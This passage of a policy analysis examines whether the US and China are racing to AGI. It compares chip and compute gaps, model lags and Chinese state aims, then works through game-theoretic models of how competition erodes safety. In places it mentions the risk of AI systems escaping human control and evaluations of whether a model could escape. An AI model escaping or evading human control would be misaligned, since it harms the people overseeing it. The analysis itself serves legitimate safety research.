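The gap in new chips is even wider. Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each one is less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, combine these differences to estimate that Huawei produces about 25 times less total compute. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* similarly puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, down from 5% in 2025, and projects a fall to 2% in 2027.

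China's main bottleneck in making AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing as Huawei out of each gigabyte, up from nearly three times in 2026. Eleven times nine is about 100, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia from Chinese memory alone. If it also smuggled in ten times that much memory, it would reach only 11%.

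Even these comparisons make Chinese chips look better than they are, because an H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

### Money, electricity and researchers

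Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the combined planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. By October, the company plans listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* added up to as much as $740 billion. Spending is a good guide to how much compute American companies will have in a year or two, but a worse one for Chinese companies, which cannot freely buy the best chips even when they have the money. Much of the American spending also goes towards serving customers.

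China is ahead of the United States in electricity supply. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's power supply, and the think tank IFP says that China can generate several times as much as the United States. So far this has not made up for China's shortage of chips. ARI's *The Weakest Link* estimates that Chinese data centres used 140 terawatt-hours in 2024, against 184 to 231 in the United States. China was therefore using at least 60% as much electricity in its data centres, yet two years later it has perhaps a seventh or a ninth of the AI compute. The comparison is rough because the electricity figures cover every kind of data centre. But a lack of power is plainly not holding China back, and it could quickly plug in more chips if it could get them.

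Researchers are the hardest input to count. IFP notes that China produces more PhD graduates in science and engineering than the United States. But Wang points out that American labs hire many researchers from China, who come for the pay, the colleagues and access to far more compute. The number of graduates is therefore a weak indicator of who will work on the most advanced models.

### Why the measures disagree

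The American lead is months when measured by benchmarks and years when measured by chips, partly because the two measure different stages of the work. Compute is an input, and a country can waste it or use it for something else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, a ratio far below the national one. Research also does not speed up in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5.

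At that rate, a Chinese lab should fall almost six months further behind every year. But on Raschka's index the gap has shrunk. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. (*How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out, so sources disagree about whether it has shrunk since.) Either compute matters less than Parrack thinks, or Chinese labs are getting help from somewhere.

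Chinese labs have had at least three kinds of help, according to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*: smuggled Nvidia chips, others rented in data centres outside China, and distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. Parekh reports that Washington and the American labs moved against all three in November 2026, and expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from three to six.

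Any ratio between the two countries' compute depends heavily on whether the chips China rents through foreign clouds count as Chinese. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, twelve times the compute at Horinger, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese labs can train on these chips now but could lose access to them suddenly.

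Because of distillation, a three-month lag in test scores shows how quickly Chinese labs can reach a level that someone else has already reached. It is poor evidence of how quickly they could go beyond that level, which the first country to build AGI will have to do without anyone to copy.

All the lags in the table also compare released models, and Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American labs hold their best models back for longer than Chinese labs do, the true gap is larger than any of these figures. Nobody outside the companies can say by how much, and this gap matters most for who gets to AGI first.

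### How long a pause the lead could absorb

A leader that slows down loses its lead after L / (v − s) months, where L is the lead in months, s is the leader's speed during the slowdown and v is the follower's speed, with both speeds given as fractions of the leader's normal pace. If the leader stops completely and the follower moves at the leader's normal pace, a three-month lead lasts three months. If the leader slows to half speed instead, the lead lasts six months.

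The table uses an American lead of three months, as on Raschka's index, and one of eight months, as CAISI found. The slow follower moves at 1/1.9 of the American pace, Parrack's estimate for a lab with less compute. The fast follower's pace comes from Mozilla's finding that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

| Follower's pace | Leader stops, 3-month lead | Leader stops, 8-month lead | Leader at half speed, 3-month lead | Leader at half speed, 8-month lead |
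|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the leader's | 2 months | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Same as the leader's | 3 months | 8 months | 6 months | 16 months |
| About half the leader's | 6 months | 15 months | Lead barely shrinks | Lead barely shrinks |

The top row is probably too pessimistic. Mozilla's figures imply that open models would catch up within eleven months even if nobody slowed down, but METR's own doubling time for the best models since 2023 is just over four months, which leaves hardly any difference in pace between them and open models. The bottom row is hard to reconcile with how well Chinese labs have kept up so far, unless they did so by copying.

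If copying explains how closely Chinese labs follow American ones, they would slow down during an American pause. A lab that could only imitate would match the last American release after three to eight months and then stall, so the United States could pause for much longer without being overtaken. Chinese labs most likely fall somewhere between pure imitation and full independence. If the United States had a three-month lead and stopped completely for a year, a follower that kept up the full pre-pause American pace would end up nine months ahead, and one that dropped to about half that pace after catching up would end up nearly five months ahead.

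All of this assumes steady speeds, which becomes less believable the longer the pause. A Chinese lab would accelerate, as Anthropic has, once its models were good enough to speed up its own research. Haste also causes delays. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a more careful pace might lose less time than the table implies.

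The United States could therefore delay a model by one or two months for testing and stay ahead, even if its lead is as short as the lowest measurement, unless each new model needs a similar delay and the lost time adds up. It could stop for a full year and stay ahead only if its lead is at the long end of the estimates and Chinese labs progress slowly without American models to learn from.

Parrack argues that the US lead in compute matters more than its lead of some months in models. Even if Chinese models drew level, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of its own. If China had one unit of compute and the United States had nine, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times China's remaining half. That is a strong reason to think the United States could survive losing its lead in models, at least while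 power depends on how much AI a country can run. The argument is weaker if a slightly better model can outdo many copies of a worse one. It also depends on the chip gap lasting through the pause, and renting could narrow that gap, since 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents would be more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2.

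## What China is aiming for, and who is racing whom

China's main national programme for AI, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through manufacturing, science, education, health care and other sectors, and contains no plan to build AGI. In August 2025, the State Council set a target of over 70% use of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. According to Transformer, AI Plus never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent purposes are to strengthen the economy and deal with China's demographic problems.

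The race argument requires China to be trying to reach AGI first, not just wanting good AI. The Chinese government's plans do not show that goal, but the leaders of several Chinese companies say publicly that they want AGI.

### The government's plans and money

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. The advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. In 2024 the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek released models that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke considered equal to Western ones. A government that wanted AGI would have had good reason to fund those labs heavily. Instead, Beijing stepped up its promotion of AI adoption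 and tried to increase the supply of compute and data for companies of all sizes.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. That comparison is close to Jeffrey Ding's view of how technology makes countries powerful.

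Some Chinese scholars still hold this view after the AI breakthroughs of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes an article by Jiang Yuhao in a Chinese policy journal. Jiang argues that huge spending on AI has raised productivity among data-centre operators and software developers but hardly at all in other industries. Jiang also argues that current models can do only explicit, codifiable work, which is hard to reconcile with their recent mathematical proofs. But the productivity argument does not depend on how models perform in tests, and it is the one that matters most to a government concerned with growth.

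Official language has become slightly more ambitious. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so officials who use it may mean a versatile tool rather than a machine that matches human abilities. The commitment is also cautious and does not tie the country to any particular approach.

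Older statements sound more like a race. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI (quoted in slides from a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh, *AGI*). In October 2018 Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites that order and argues that Party leaders treat AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. These statements are good evidence that China wants to lead in AI but weak evidence about AGI, because a country can want to lead in an important industry without expecting the first AGI to settle the contest.

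China's spending does not look like an AGI project either. Amadori and colleagues report a government investment of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI and robotics. Their source is an announcement by the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, so much of the money may be ordinary lending. Even if China spent it all in one year, the total would be about a fifth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

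The government has also made no concerted effort to bring the country's compute under central control, a step Transformer calls necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. This is the most persuasive evidence about the state's aims. A government that wanted one enormous training run would have good reason to pool China's scarce advanced chips. Leaving them spread across competing companies makes sense if the aim is for many companies to use AI.

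### Efficiency, adoption and robots

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. He attributes this partly to government policy and partly to shortages of chips and money.

Efficiency means getting more out of each chip. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. With sparse attention, a model compares only selected parts of a long text instead of every part with every other. Quantisation stores a model's numbers less precisely, using 8 or even 4 bits for each, and can halve the memory the model needs. Chan says DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on complex reasoning, probably with far less compute. He thinks distillation explains some of this success but not most of it, since Chinese labs have published real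 innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

Chinese companies give models away to win users, then charge for services built around them. Their models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

The physical side includes robotaxis, delivery drones, humanoid robots and smartphones that operate apps for their owners. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched one such phone, but these phones have had trouble getting access to major apps like WeChat. China has an advantage here because its factories can make the hardware cheaply and in large numbers.

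Chan's account of what Chinese companies are doing is convincing, but some of it would also fit a country trying to reach AGI. A lab short of chips has to use them efficiently whatever its goal, and better training methods help with AGI as much as with cheap chatbots. Spending on robots could also be part of an effort to reach AGI. Transformer notes that Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both believe that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world, which makes robotics a step towards it in their view.

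Publishing models is harder to reconcile with a race for lasting power. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have a strong reason to stop its best labs from giving their models to American rivals. Beijing has not stopped them, although Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. Alibaba has a commercial reason to do this, because it can more easily charge for a model that nobody else can run.

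### Chinese companies that want AGI

Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as prominent exceptions to his account. In September 2025, Wu described AGI as only the starting point and superintelligence as Alibaba's goal, going further than most American executives. Zhipu's leaders also say they want AGI.

These ambitions have had much less funding than their American equivalents. According to Transformer, Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a company with little money can still matter if it only needs to copy and improve on what others have built.

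Chinese lab leaders have also begun to discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet expect superintelligence. If so, they are working on the process that Aschenbrenner expects to lead from AGI to superintelligence, but do not expect that result themselves.

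Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie draws a different lesson than American advocates of racing do. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a newspaper column, quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to keep every country safe.

People who claim that China is not racing often compare the Chinese state with American companies, which weakens their case. In the United States, too, companies are the ones trying to build AGI, while the White House has mostly defined winning by market share. Official plans don't clearly show either government racing to AGI, but companies in both countries say they are trying to build it, and the American ones have far more compute and money.

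### What outsiders cannot see

The Chinese Communist Party does not publish its leaders' private discussions, so outsiders must infer its aims from documents, budgets and behaviour. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. Beijing evidently thinks Chinese labs have secrets worth protecting, but a government might take the same precaution for engineers in other industries, such as batteries.

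Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet of the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. This is only weak evidence against a secret programme, since a well-hidden one would leave few signs. The shortage of chips is better evidence against one. To rival the largest American site, a secret project would need more 910C chips than Huawei had sold in total by March 2026, or a very large number of foreign chips, and the companies that lost those chips would notice. A smaller project could stay hidden, as could a private understanding between the Party and a leading lab.

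### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the best-known argument against the race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*. He disputes the strong version, in which China is racing the United States to superintelligence to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

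Amadori and colleagues reproduce a passage arguing that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". Ó hÉigeartaigh finds the strong version of the US-China race narrative almost exclusively in the West, and says it misrepresents how people in China think about AI. Many of its promoters stand to gain investment, looser rules or influence. He says the race to AGI that does exist is mainly among companies headquartered in the United States.

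Most of his evidence about China is given above: advisers who doubt that AGI is near, plans centred on development, and no Manhattan Project. In their joint article in The Wire China, he and Loke add that China has been strengthening its oversight of AI, citing work on a national AI law, a proposed oversight system for AI security, and a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They do not claim that China's approach is perfect or that rivalry will disappear.

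China specialists at other institutions broadly agree with him. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story about one lab reaching AGI and starting a new era for humanity, and that he sees little of this in Chinese discussion. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths, which include its industry, specialised data and many mid-level engineers. The Transformer article is not independent support, because it draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

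Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a strong case that nobody has shown China's government to be racing to AGI. The word "fiction" goes too far if it suggests that Americans have nothing to respond to, because China's leaders asked for a first-mover advantage and Chinese labs follow American ones closely. A better reading of his argument is that American officials treated a real rivalry over an important technology as a race to AGI, a goal their Chinese counterparts had not adopted.

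#### Intentions can change

Chinese leaders could decide at any time that AGI is decisive. Most of the evidence of scepticism among their advisers dates from 2025, before AI proved famous theorems and METR measured faster progress at Anthropic. Chinese officials can read those results too. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, predicts that China will monitor American AI development closely because doing so is in its strategic interest.

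If Beijing changed its mind and decided to pursue AGI, it could take control of existing chips and merge research teams within months, but making enough chips to match American compute would take years. The United States would probably see some signs, such as a sudden concentration of chips, an end to published models or the absence of leading researchers from conferences. The possibility that Beijing will change its mind is a good reason to watch for these signs, but a weaker one for skipping safety work now.

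Advocates of racing often reply that China would race whatever the United States did. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that this claim is common, but that people who discuss the race usually do not examine such assumptions separately. Evidence that China is not racing today does not refute a claim about what it would do later. But advocates still need to explain why a government that has not made AGI a priority while the United States races would do so if the United States slowed down.

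#### A follower does not need to announce a race

China could let American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars finding out what works, then copy it. According to Lawfare, racing ahead often speeds up competitors because AI advances are so easy to copy. A country following this plan would publish modest official goals, spend little, and keep its models a few months behind the frontier, which is roughly what China does.

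This is the stronger of the two objections because the existing evidence cannot rule it out. But if China plans to follow, the United States gains less from moving faster, and better protection against theft and distillation would do more to preserve its lead. The danger for the United States would come late in the race, if a Chinese lab that had followed closely for years automated its own research and no longer needed to copy anyone.

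### The *Qiushi* essay

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival, and that in an "intelligence explosion" it might develop goals at odds with what people expect of it. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which need not mean AI that rapidly improves itself.

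Sheehan called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing AI development. Both readings can be right, because publishing an essay in a theory journal gives officials permission to discuss an idea but does not oblige any ministry or company to act.

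The essay was less of a break than it first appears. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. That month Beijing published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly adds loss of control to the risks it covers. Officials later announced plans for legislation covering the whole life of an AI system. Thorbecke thinks the Party's concern with control gives it a motive to prepare, since it has little reason to tolerate machines that could weaken its hold on power. But Thorbecke says officials still publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering.

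Chinese companies have moved in the same direction, from a low starting point. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published safety reports for only 3.6% of them, about 31. Tencent has since published an 81-page report on Hy4 that includes outside tests of its most serious risks, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.

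The essay could weaken or support the race argument. A leadership that fears losing control of AI has a reason to be careful, even if it trusts nobody abroad. But a leadership that believes in an intelligence explosion also accepts the premise that makes being first seem so valuable. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Party would eventually "wake up" to AGI and compete for it. The essay is evidence that some people close to the Party recognise the danger, but it contains no sign that they want to build AGI first.

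### A race between countries or between companies

Ferguson distinguishes a race among companies from a race between superpowers. Both could be real, but they should produce different evidence, because governments and companies want different things from being ahead.

| Behaviour | If countries are racing to AGI | If companies are racing | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release timing | Each country keeps its best models from the other | Companies release models quickly to win customers | American labs sell access, and Chinese labs publish most of their leading models |
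| Spending | Governments pay and concentrate compute | Investors pay, and each company builds its own data centres | Private companies do most of the spending, and neither country has pooled its compute |
| Secrecy | Governments classify research and restrict researchers | Companies hide methods from business rivals | Mostly trade secrets, with some Chinese travel warnings |
| Chip sales | The leader refuses to sell, and the follower buys all it can | Chipmakers sell wherever they can | Washington tightened controls, then loosened them, and Beijing limited some imports |

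Release timing and spending fit a race between companies better than one between countries. An American lab that sells access to its best released model gives Chinese labs a chance to distil it, a risk that makes sense when the lab needs revenue to keep up with its American competitors. This may change for the most capable models. Thorbecke mentions reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear their unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. If the labs began to keep their best models for internal research, the need for customers would no longer explain their decisions, but outsiders would still have to find out whether the labs were worried about safety, one another or China.

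Secrecy also fits a race between companies better than one between countries, though not perfectly. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's review, it said the details could help competitors, which could mean OpenAI as easily as DeepSeek. Both countries' militaries surely keep some AI work secret, but most frontier research still happens in companies that hire from one another and sell to the public.

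Chip sales are the most informative test of whether governments are racing, because each government had to give something up. In 2022 the Biden administration cut off China's access to advanced chips at a cost to American chipmakers, and its officials privately told Axios that they wanted to keep China from winning. The United States was behaving as though it was racing China, whether or not China was racing too. Then on 9 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China, as Babic and Wong (2026), who consider "AI race" a misnomer, report in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. Rendall and colleagues treat such decisions as evidence that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race either.

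Beijing's response was even harder to explain as part of a sprint to AGI. Chan reports that Beijing limited imports of the H200 to protect its own chip industry. A government that believed AGI was two years away, and that the winner would rule, would buy every good chip on offer. Limiting imports makes sense for a government that is planning over a decade or more and fears depending on an American supplier that might cut it off again. The decision is therefore strong evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI, though it is consistent with a long technological rivalry.

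The race between companies explains most of this behaviour, and Chinese companies are part of it. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba compete with one another and stay within months of the American leaders. *The great AI game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes a contest between companies trying to protect frontier abilities and others trying to reproduce them more cheaply. That description fits American and Chinese labs well. The two governments are also competing over chips, markets and military uses, and their policies have changed more than once.

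If Anthropic hurries mainly because of OpenAI and Google rather than China, the American government could ease much of the pressure by setting the same safety requirements for all three companies, without needing China's agreement. The requirements might delay the companies by a month or two, but the United States could probably still stay ahead of China.

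## Formal models of how competition lowers safety

A developer may test an AI model less thoroughly than it would without rivals, for fear of losing to one. Researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when this happens and how much danger it adds. Their models help them find out which facts the risk depends on and check plausible-sounding arguments about races. The results are not estimates of the real risk, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in the models.

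### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

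A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower. The follower stays behind as long as

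s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.4. The follower could then win with a safety level of 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.2. It does equally well by staying behind, because the leader then has a 40% chance of a success worth half as much to the follower as its own would be.

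These leads are not measured in time, but they can be converted. A capability of 1 is the advantage a team gets by dropping all its precautions, so if dropping them saves a year, a three-month lead counts as 0.25. The table uses the formula to give the leader's chance of avoiding disaster with leads of three and eight months, the American leads over China that Raschka and CAISI measured.

| Time saved by dropping all precautions | 3-month lead, enmity 1 | 3-month lead, enmity 0.5 | 8-month lead, enmity 1 | 8-month lead, enmity 0.5 |
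|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 25% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 2 years | 13% | 25% | 33% | 67% |

The time that precautions take matters as much as the size of the lead. Either lead is long enough if full safety takes only a month or two of extra testing, but neither is if it takes two years. In the two-year case, a leader with a bitter rival takes large risks even when it is well ahead.

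#### More teams

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. With n teams, the leader's average lead over the second-best team is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as more teams join. If µ is 1, the average lead is a third with two teams, a sixth with five and an eleventh with ten. If enmity is also 1, the average safety level equals the average lead, so the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five and 91% with ten.

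*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In it, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

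#### More information

*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that teams can take more risks when they know more. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all the teams' capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the chances of disaster in these cases are 0%, 33% and 42%, respectively.

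A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With these numbers, that is 1. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI would be one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so the two effects cancel out. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is, and here it sets its safety at half its capability. The better of two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is 2/3. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader cuts its safety whenever the race is close.

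Secrecy does not always make the race safer. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when teams know no one's capability, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when every team's capability is public. Teams that know only their own capability would therefore be safer if everyone published. The rule about more teams also has an exception, because extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. At a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

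### Two countries and a shared catastrophe

Advocates of racing often describe the contest with China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In each cell of the example below, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
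| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

This leaves out any catastrophe that would hurt both countries. Suppose each country's expected loss from such a catastrophe, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is 1.5 if one country races and 2 if both do.

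| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Now A does better by being careful if B is careful, and by racing if B races. Mutual care and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning neither country gains by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a coordination game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Both countries prefer mutual care, but each is careful only if it trusts the other enough.

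How sure A must be that B will be careful depends on the payoffs. Compared with racing, A gains 0.5 by being careful if B is careful too and loses 0.5 if B races, so A should be careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful. If being the only careful country were worth −5 instead of −0.5, because the winner would dominate the loser, A would need to be 91% sure of B. But if two racing countries created more danger than one, with an expected loss of 3 instead of 2, A would do better to be careful even if B raced.

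#### RAND's version

In a RAND paper, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out a general condition. The first country to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, the extra risk of catastrophe lowers both countries' expected payoffs by c.

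A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than the loss, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, mutual caution is also stable. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.25, the gain is 2. Both countries then race if c is 1, but if c is 3, each has a reason to stay cautious as long as the other does. Since x cannot be below zero, the gain is at most half the difference in value between coming first and coming second. Mutual caution is therefore stable whenever the expected loss from a catastrophe is more than half that difference, however much acceleration improves a country's chance of coming first.

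Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Joining a rival that is already racing therefore adds no danger, and in their model it is always the right choice. They acknowledge that this would change if a second racer made a catastrophe more likely, as it does in the example above.

#### How likely a catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance that the winner loses control of its AI exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the harm from losing control. This threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is equally bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could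 be stable.

The post replies to people such as Hunter Ash, who argued that a country that holds back cannot deter one that builds AGI in secret, unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The post is correct that the dividing line does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the amount of trust each country needs does, as the change from −0.5 to −5 showed. Ash's worry is a good reason to demand strong evidence that a rival is holding back, but it does not turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

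Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, and conclude that cooperation could be worthwhile even if checks on a rival were far from perfect. In their example, each country gets 10 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a mutual race and 0 from being left behind. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. But these numbers make being left behind only slightly worse than a mutual race, although the paper assumes that states see being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. With a larger penalty for being left behind, cooperation would require much better checks.

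Nearly all of these results depend on a catastrophe harming both countries. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses a series of games for RAND and suggests that conditions for cooperation could appear when existential and systemic risks accumulate. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the participant that skips safety moves faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it alone suffers if something goes wrong. This reasonably describes a company that loses its customers when its product fails, but not loss of control, where a careful country could suffer as much as the careless one.

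### When the race lasts for years

Real developers choose their speed repeatedly and can watch their rivals, so they can reward restraint and punish haste.

Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a series of rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. In the simplest version, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it. Mutual caution is then stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

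where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. C is what a country earns each round while both are careful, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. Take the numbers that produced a prisoner's dilemma, a gain of 2 and a cost of 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, being careful has to earn 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

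This condition is hard to meet, because a country that accelerates alone probably gains more in the meantime. If each country threatens to punish acceleration by accelerating permanently itself, and AGI is still far off, each only has to gain more from caution than from a race in which both accelerate. But the threat is weaker when AGI is close, because little time remains to carry it out.

#### Racing and pacing

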